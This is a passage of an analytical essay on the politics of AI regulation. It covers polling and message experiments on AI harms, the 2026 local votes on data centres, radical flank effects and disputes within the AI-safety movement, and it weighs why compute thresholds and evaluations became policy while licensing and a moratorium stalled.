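People also agree with worries they would not have raised themselves. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. Only 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. When YouGov asked Americans specifically about AI, 44% said it was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction, according to Wilson. The gap is large, but it isn't an exact measure of the effect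 of prompting, because the countries and questions differ.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among important problems. The paper argues that when an issue ranks so low, companies and officials influence policy more than voters do.

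Some campaigners accept this diagnosis. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". It predicts that future incidents will quickly make the issue more important to them. The prediction is plausible, but the surveys above predate the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't test it.

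### Which harms make people willing to act?

Campaigners who want AI to matter more to voters have to decide which danger to talk about. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a randomised trial on this question. 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and said what they were willing to do. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results.

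Environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The scores are relative to one another, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and present harms moved people more than future ones. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial recorded some behaviour as well as intentions.

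An American experiment reached a similar result by another method. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 people, three for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question displayed four messages, and the person picked the one most likely to make them act and the one least likely to. A simple score for a message is

(times picked as most − times picked as least) / times shown.

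A score of zero means people picked it as often for one as for the other. Each person saw 60 messages in all, so each of the 18 came up about three times per person.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six. The researchers say this is partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

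A forced choice always ranks some message last, so the test can't show that messages about extinction have no effect. The test also used only three messages per theme, so one unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been zero. The ranking of jobs was also less useful than it looks, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, and often felt that retraining was their own responsibility.

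Neither experiment compared remedies. Both measured whether a harm makes people willing to act, and someone angry about electricity use could want a carbon tax, a compute threshold or a pause. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, came a little closer to comparing remedies. They gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for government subsidies of technology that uses AI. Framing can therefore change what people want from the state, but "regulation" in general covers most of the remedies in dispute.

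Campaigners can warn about more than one danger. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms. This is evidence against the fear that talk of extinction crowds out other subjects, though it doesn't show that such talk leads people to vote.

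### The data-centre votes

On 3 November 2026 American voters had a chance to act on one of the harms that had scored well. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45 local ballot measures on data centres the morning after, but the settled figure is 41, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia. Voters chose to limit development in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large projects. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) puts the year's total at 47 by 13 November, with 46 decided against the developers and four more due for a vote in December.

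None of the ten states in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) voted to ban data centres, although its headline claimed that all of them had. The votes were local. Of the approved measures, only five were full bans and another twelve were partial bans. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that many of the rest set conditions, such as a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, or a halt of as little as 180 days.

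In the Ohio towns of Urbana and Hubbard, 76% and 77% voted for outright bans on data centres. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, not officials, had started more than half of the measures, and that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The spending figure comes from Data Center Resistance, which opposes data centres. Citizens' petitions tend to start where opposition is already strong, so the local results alone don't show national opinion. But an August poll by the news site Heatmap, which The New Republic cites, found that 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities.

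PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Marching takes more effort than voting, so comparing turnout with votes somewhat favours the data-centre campaigners. It also helped them that voters can see the building and the electricity bill, and that a town can stop a project by itself, whereas someone who fears superintelligence has no local official to complain to. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door.

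A town that turns away a data centre doesn't stop anyone from training a larger model, because the developer can build somewhere else. National Law Review points out that local limits may raise the value of sites that already have permission and power. The companies that own those sites would then gain from the restrictions. If enough places refused, the shortage of computing power could slow AI development, but few of the voters seem to have wanted this.

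In an NBC exit poll reported by Engadget, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't separate voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about losing control of AI. Still, it suggests that AI's low ranking in the June 2025 survey is out of date, at least in the United States.

### Radical demands and radical tactics

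Some supporters of a pause think that demanding one can be useful even if no legislature adopts it, because a bill for compulsory testing may look mild by comparison. Their opponents fear that legislators who hear calls for a ban will stop listening to anyone who talks about catastrophe. Sociologists call both possibilities the radical flank effect. In 1984 Herbert Haines found evidence of a helpful effect in the American civil rights movement, where moderate organisations received more outside money as militant groups emerged.

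It is hard to isolate a radical group's effect in historical cases, so Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in 2022 in two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group constant, varied the second group's demands and tactics, and then measured support for the moderates.

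Participants supported a moderate group more when another group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with them more. Radical demands did not produce this effect.

That counts against the theory that asking for a pause makes licensing look reasonable. PauseAI combines a far-reaching demand with mostly conventional tactics, such as lobbying and lawful marches, and the Sanders–Casar bill is ordinary legislation. Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI's offices are closer to the tactics in the experiment, though far milder than destroying property. The public may not even consider a pause extreme, since about half of Americans supported one in 2023.

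The experiment also made it easy to compare radical and moderate groups, but *Do Words Matter* (2026), a study of how the media describe protest, notes that in everyday life people may read about a single protest with no moderate group beside it. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a more realistic trial. British participants who read an article about disruptive protest were more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems, and their support for three environmental policies rose slightly. But fewer of them called themselves environmentalists, and their willingness to act didn't measurably change. The trial didn't test the radical flank effect because it included no moderate group, but it suggests that protest can help a cause while making people less likely to identify with it.

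Legislators may respond differently from survey participants. A company that fears a ban might accept audits to head it off, and the proposed ban would then help the moderates without changing any voter's mind. The Alliance for Secure AI used this contrast when it responded to Sanders's bill by asking for something milder. It is unknown whether that won over anyone in Congress.

### Quarrels over the remedy

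Movements often argue about such questions. In 1993 Robert Benford published a study of 51 disputes within the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, based partly on his own time in peace groups in Texas. Some disputes were about the diagnosis of the problem and some about the remedy. Others, which he called frame resonance disputes, were about how to present the case so that people would respond to it. Benford found that infighting could exhaust a movement and drive people away, but could also lead groups to divide the work among themselves.

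Whether a demand counts as radical depends on what others in the movement want. In the 1980s, a mutual halt to building nuclear weapons, called the "freeze", was the moderate demand because others wanted to abolish the weapons altogether. In AI policy, a halt is one of the more radical demands.

In late 2023, effective altruists argued over whether calling for a pause was bad politics. Critics of the slogan also feared advanced AI, but they wanted campaigners to follow the example of people who oppose new housing, who rarely ask for a national halt to construction. Those opponents benefit from planning rules that require builders to get permission, and they object to one project at a time. The critics argued that AI campaigners should likewise demand that companies prove their models safe, because this sounds like common sense and doesn't make the campaigners look hostile to progress.

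Supporters of the slogan replied that opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops attacked the technologies outright and often won. They also argued that builders have no rivals in China and far less power than AI companies. If nobody can prove that a model is safe, they said, then requiring proof amounts to a pause, and campaigners may as well say so. Some also worried that weaker rules would reassure people without protecting them, and so use up the public's concern.

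The polls modestly favour the critics, since 70% supported FDA-style regulation and 51% supported a pause in the same survey. But in the 2026 votes, voters approved bans and temporary halts by wide margins, so the word "moratorium" is not the obstacle the critics thought it was. Those voters were stopping a building near their homes, however, and no proposal to halt AI training has yet appeared on a ballot.

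Safety advocates also disagreed about what to trade for a remedy when Dean Ball and Anton Leicht suggested accepting broad preemption of state AI laws in return for federal rules on frontier models. The message experiments support the fear that safety advocates will lose influence to other causes, since messages about jobs and children move people more than messages about extinction. But the same results also give safety advocates a reason to be wary of the deal. If extinction mobilises so few people, they need allies who can mobilise more, and a broad deal would cancel the state laws that matter most to those allies. The narrower exchange that Shakeel Hashim preferred would avoid much of this problem.

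The two sides disagree about whether anger over visible harms can get rules passed against less visible ones. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how the climate movement did this by connecting traffic pollution, which people could smell, with warming decades away. Cutting traffic reduces both. Remedies for AI's visible and less visible harms overlap less. A 25-megawatt cap on a data centre in Ohio does not require anyone to test a model, and a law against AI companions for children could pass without addressing catastrophic risks. Incident reports and independent audits would serve people concerned about either kind of harm, so an alliance is most likely to start there.

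## Why did some remedies spread and others not?

Popularity alone doesn't explain which remedies became policy. Few voters can have an opinion about a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, yet compute thresholds are law in Europe and California. No country has adopted the pause that about half of Americans supported in 2023. Testing and research funding have also become normal practice, but no American or European legislature has required developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model.

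Six other explanations are worth testing: how clear the demand was, whether a detailed proposal was ready at the right moment, which legal powers officials already had, how much the remedy would cost developers, which experts had access to government, and whether rivalry with China ruled the remedy out.

### How clear was the demand?

In their review of research on framing, Benford and Snow found only one systematic study of whether framing helps a movement get what it wants. In that study, Daniel Cress and David Snow followed 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities. They looked for four kinds of success: a seat on bodies that made decisions about homelessness, resources for the organisation, legal rights, and relief such as shelter. They also recorded which of six advantages each organisation had: a stable structure, disruptive tactics, allies on the city council, a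 city agency concerned with homelessness, a clear diagnosis, and a clear remedy.

Cress and Snow then used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same result. They found six combinations that led to at least one kind of success. A clear diagnosis, a clear remedy or both appeared most often, and no other condition appeared in more than three combinations. Snow co-wrote both the study and the review that praises it, but the review cautions that one such study "hardly demonstrates conclusively" that framing matters for movements in general.

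The remedies that were easiest to understand generally spread the least. Anyone can understand a demand to stop, and most people know that medicines need approval, yet the moratorium and licensing did worse than compute thresholds, which are harder to understand.

One reply is that a demand can be simple without being specific. The 2023 letter called for a halt to systems "more powerful than GPT-4" without defining the phrase, while a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is obscure but exact. Polletta and Chen argue in *Narrative and Social Movements* that institutions require claims in a particular form. For example, a judge may ask women who allege discrimination to tell their own stories, even though individual stories can't document a statistical pattern. Someone drafting a law likewise needs a definition that lets each company determine whether the law applies to it, which a demand that works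 well in a public campaign may not provide.

Polletta and Chen also doubt that clear and consistent frames generally persuade better, a claim they call "more asserted than empirically tested". The early history of AI safety gives them some support. The 2015 letter on research attracted thousands of signatures partly because it was vague enough for people with very different fears to sign.

### Was a proposal ready at the right moment?

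The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation based on timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three processes that run largely independently. Officials notice a problem, often because of a crisis. Specialists develop proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power wants them. Politics changes with elections and the public mood. A new policy becomes likely during the short periods when all three come together, which Kingdon called policy windows. People who already have a proposal can then attach it to the current problem.

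AI policy has had two such periods. The first followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when the EU was already negotiating its AI Act. A compute threshold was easy to add to a draft. Licensing was harder because there were no standards for judging applications, and there was no way to verify a pause. The second period began with Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face attack in 2026. Within months, members of Congress had introduced bills for emergency suspensions, kill switches and a ban on superintelligence.

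Kingdon's theory explains well why so much happened in two bursts. It explains the choice between remedies less well, because an analyst who knows the outcome can always conclude that the successful proposal was ready and the failed one was not. SB 1047 was a complete bill that had passed both houses of the California legislature when Governor Newsom vetoed it. A follower of Kingdon could answer that the politics were wrong, but if the theory allows that answer, it is hard to imagine a result that would count against it.

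### Which powers did officials already have?

Officials can act fastest with powers they already hold. A science agency can award grants without a new law, and a government institute can test a model if the developer agrees. The reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. No American law gave officials an equally obvious way to halt all large training runs or license every frontier model.

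This explanation also accounts for why some measures outlasted others. The order's reporting rule ended with a change of president, while the statutory thresholds in the EU and California remained.

But those statutes also count against the explanation, because the EU and California created new duties instead of relying on old ones. The evidence still fits a weaker version, that legislators prefer to extend institutions they know. California assigned incident reports to its existing Office of Emergency Services and dropped the new agency proposed in SB 1047. European authorities have long been able to take dangerous products off the market, which may be why the European Commission can withdraw an AI model and no Californian official can. Officials must also want to use the powers they have. The Defense Production Act remained available after January 2025, but President Trump didn't use it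 to restore the reports.

### What would it cost developers?

Research grants cost developers nothing, tests and reports take some staff time, a licence can delay a product, and a moratorium can stop one. Roughly, the more a remedy burdens developers, the less widely it has been adopted. This is what one would expect if companies resist burdensome remedies and politicians listen to them.

Corporations have many lobbyists to make their case. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted the federal lobbyists whose disclosures mentioned AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. The number rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025, or from 11% to 26% of all federal lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings between lobbyists and clients in 2025. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work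 that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

Tanglis and O'Grady's figures don't establish their conclusion that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Lobbying disclosures list the subject of a conversation but usually not the position the lobbyist took. The American Hospital Association, Netflix and Walmart are among the clients with the most AI lobbyists, but none has an obvious stake in rules for frontier models. Lobbying also grew partly because politicians had become interested. The number of clients lobbying on AI tripled in 2023, the year Congress began to discuss licences, according to an analysis by the campaign-finance group OpenSecrets, reported by Truthout.

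Frontier developers have a clearer stake, and their lobbying spending is still rising. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports a total of $5.79 million from the companies' own filings and attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter.

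These sums cover every subject the companies raised, including some where they wanted more regulation. According to Infobae, Anthropic's list included a bill on export controls and another that would make data-centre companies pay electricity costs that now fall on households. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity evaluations, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information.

Successive drafts of the same law provide better evidence for the cost explanation. Companies had asked for some of the most important amendments to SB 1047, and the duties that survived were mostly cheap to comply with. But Newsom vetoed the bill despite these concessions, so the evidence is clearer that cost affects a law's wording than that it affects whether the law is enacted.

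### Did election money decide it?

In August 2025, critics of AI regulation launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. NOTUS (2026) reported that the network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Public First, which wants stricter rules, formed a few months later to oppose the network. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that such groups copy a super PAC from the cryptocurrency industry, which built a large fund to punish opponents and reward friends in both parties.

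The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Prominent backers | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei | The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
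| Spending on Alex Bores's primary in New York | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little because it supported many candidates in safe seats. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans with AI super PAC backing lost. That claim is hard to reconcile with the table unless it refers only to the closer races. Leading the Future's largest loss was Senator Darline Graham's seat in South Carolina, a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

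The defeat of Bores, who had written New York's AI law, was Leading the Future's best-known success, but it may have hurt the network more than it helped. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. Winning candidates also didn't always do what their backers wanted. The network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulation. Fortune (2026) had already concluded in June, after 35 elections, that AI companies were getting very little for their money.

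Public First spent money in support of regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI exaggerated when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. Wealthy opponents of regulation did, however, give far more to candidates and parties outside these two networks. This spending cannot explain the laws that legislatures passed or weakened in 2024 and 2025, because most of it came later.

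Money can still go further when a donor wants to stop a law. Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of getting through each of three stages: the House, the Senate and the president. Its overall chance is

0.6³ ≈ 22%.

A bill's chance of becoming law rises only to 36% if its supporters guarantee that it passes one stage, but falls to zero if its opponents guarantee that it fails one. The calculation treats the stages as independent, which they aren't, but it shows why an even contest between the two networks would still favour the one that prefers no law.

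### Did experts inside government decide it?

Supporters of AI safety have also paid for people to work in government. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) described the funder's influence as covert and pointed to its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

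Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work in government. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies or select fellows for their views. The programme has kept growing. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* quotes Horizon's statement that its programmes helped over 150 people move into technology policy in three years. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised posts of up to two years for the 2027 group, in biotechnology as well as AI.

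That is a small number compared with 3,570 lobbyists, but a fellow may help write the bill that the lobbyists are trying to change. None of these accounts measures what the fellows changed. Executive Order 14110 provides more direct evidence of expert influence. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, which received some of the funding for its AI work from Open Philanthropy, had helped draft the order's reporting requirements.

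If access for experts were decisive, though, licensing should have done much better. RAND's president asked Congress for it in 2023, and specialists from universities and leading developers had worked out how it could work. The explanation does fit the moratorium, which had many scientists behind it but few policy staff. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, has complained that many effective altruist organisations won't fund public campaigns for one because they fear losing influence with AI companies. If she is right, the network that helped get compute thresholds into law also held back the pause.

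### Did rivalry with China rule some remedies out?

A government worried about falling behind China has reason to reject anything that slows its own developers. It can still welcome research and testing, which help it learn what models can do. OpenAI appealed to this worry in its March 2025 submission to the Trump administration. Transformer reports that the company stressed the race with China and insisted that any cooperation on testing be voluntary. The EU, which has fewer leading developers to protect, passed the stricter law.

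American policy on chips doesn't fit this explanation. Bloomberg Government reported that the administration let Nvidia sell AI chips to China and that legislators dropped limits on such sales from the 2026 defence bill. A government concerned above all with staying ahead of China would probably not have allowed these sales, though the administration has since tightened its chip controls. Officials and companies probably give rivalry more weight when it supports something they already want.

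International rivalry is a good reason to expect a moratorium to fail if only the United States adopts it. It explains less about the smaller choices that took up most of the legislative debates, such as whether to audit a model before or after its release.

### Comparing the explanations

The table below counts a remedy as having spread if it had become common practice or binding law in the United States or the EU by early December 2026. The other rows show which remedies would have spread if a single explanation accounted for everything.

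| Explanation | Research funding | Licensing | Compute threshold | Evaluation | Moratorium | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What happened* | *Spread* | *Stalled* | *Spread* | *Spread* | *Stalled* | |
| Clear demand | Stall | Spread | Stall | Spread | Spread | 1 of 5 |
| Proposal ready in time | Spread | Stall | Spread | Spread | Stall | 5 of 5 |
| Existing legal powers | Spread | Stall | Spread | Spread | Stall | 5 of 5 |
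| Low cost to developers | Spread | Stall | Spread | Spread | Stall | 5 of 5 |
| Expert support | Spread | Spread | Spread | Spread | Stall | 4 of 5 |
| Rivalry with China | Spread | Stall | Spread | Spread | Stall | 5 of 5 |

Four explanations fit the outcome of every remedy, so we can't use the scores to choose between them. The explanations overlap, because a remedy that costs developers little also does little to slow them against China, and officials are more likely to have the power to carry it out. Six explanations that can each be true or false of a remedy allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and there are only five remedies. Cress and Snow had a milder form of the same problem with 15 organisations.

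The scores are also generous, because anyone filling in the table already knows how things turned out. For example, someone who defined clarity as precision would have predicted that thresholds would succeed, and could have raised the first explanation's score. The places compared also didn't decide independently, since the American states copied the 10²⁶ threshold from the federal government and New York copied much of California's law. Including China might change the result. Since 2023 its regulator has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch, which is close to a licence, though much of the assessment concerns political content.

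ChatGPT and the 2026 incidents made politicians more interested in every remedy at once, so a remedy's progress afterwards is weak evidence for any explanation of why it did better than another. A better test is to look at cases where the explanations imply different outcomes.

### Four hard cases

Cost, legal powers and rivalry with China can each explain why the pause polled well but did not become law. The November 2026 votes on data centres help to separate these explanations. Voters approved nearly all the proposed limits, although the industry reportedly far outspent local campaigners. These limits were expensive for developers, so high cost and heavy spending by opponents don't always defeat a popular demand. Unlike supporters of a pause, the towns had the legal power to decide the matter themselves by direct vote. They also didn't have to worry about China, since a single town's decision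 can't slow the whole country.

The order that introduced the 10²⁶ compute threshold was revoked in January 2025, but California put the same figure into law that September, although Newsom had criticised such thresholds a year earlier. Existing powers alone therefore cannot explain why the threshold spread. Copying a familiar number was convenient, and a high threshold also exempts most companies, which then have less reason to lobby against the law. But a threshold can trigger almost any duty, so it is more like a component than a complete remedy, and its wide use is weak evidence of how strict governments were willing to be.

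Cost and rivalry are least able to explain the return of licensing in June 2026. Ten days after an executive order disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, which hurt a leading American developer during a race with China. Kingdon's theory and existing powers explain this better, because an alarming report reached officials who already had a legal tool they could use. The tool also determined the form of the rule. Export law deals with foreigners, so the department's letter restricted models by their users' nationality, which no advocate of licensing had proposed.

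The Center for American Progress, which called this de facto licensing, still wants Congress to consider a clear, temporary power for the government to restrict a model, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Critics who object to licensing without a law may therefore support a similar power if Congress enacts it.

If cost drives developers' positions, their change of position is the most surprising case. OpenAI opposed mandatory testing in March 2025, but in November 2026 it proposed limits that no frontier developer should cross until its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic's position changed less. In March 2025 it told the Trump administration that developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and its later proposals would let the government block a model.

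OpenAI may have made its proposal because it was less burdensome than the alternatives, if those were slowing down alone or accepting whatever Congress imposed after the incidents of 2026. Genuine alarm would explain the proposal equally well. OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection between July and September, before it published its plan, which suggests that it was serious, but a company that only wanted its rivals to slow down would need the same protection.

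### Words, mechanisms and strength

People who say that a remedy "spread" may mean that others adopted its vocabulary or its mechanism, or that a law kept its original strictness. AI policy has many examples of only one of these happening.

| Remedy | Vocabulary | Mechanism | Strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Common since 2015 | Grants from governments, donors and companies | Had little to lose, because it bound nobody |
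| Licensing | Officials disclaimed it in 2026 | Official review before some releases | Full force for 18 days in June 2026 |
| Compute threshold | Common among specialists | Laws in the EU and American states | Triggers reports and tests; the proposed caps failed |
| Evaluation | Common | Government institutes, company frameworks, EU law | Rarely obliges anyone to hold back a model |
| Moratorium | Developers prefer "pacing" | Waiting periods, delayed training runs | Short or voluntary so far |

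The vocabulary, mechanisms and strictness of remedies seem to have different explanations. Vocabulary depends heavily on the audience. "Licensing" reminds Americans of bureaucracy, so an administration can avoid the word while reviewing models before release. Mechanisms seem to follow legal powers and expert advice, because somebody has to make them work. The burden on developers best explains strictness. For instance, companies accepted safety frameworks but kept the right to rewrite them, and California legislators made those frameworks binding without removing that right.

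The three can also change at different times. Supporters of a pause failed to win acceptance for the word in 2023, when developers dismissed it, but the same companies later adopted parts of the mechanism under another name. The FRONTIER Act would go further in one respect, because it could force a developer to stop work, but only after an official had found an imminent danger. The 2023 letter called for developers to stop before any such finding.
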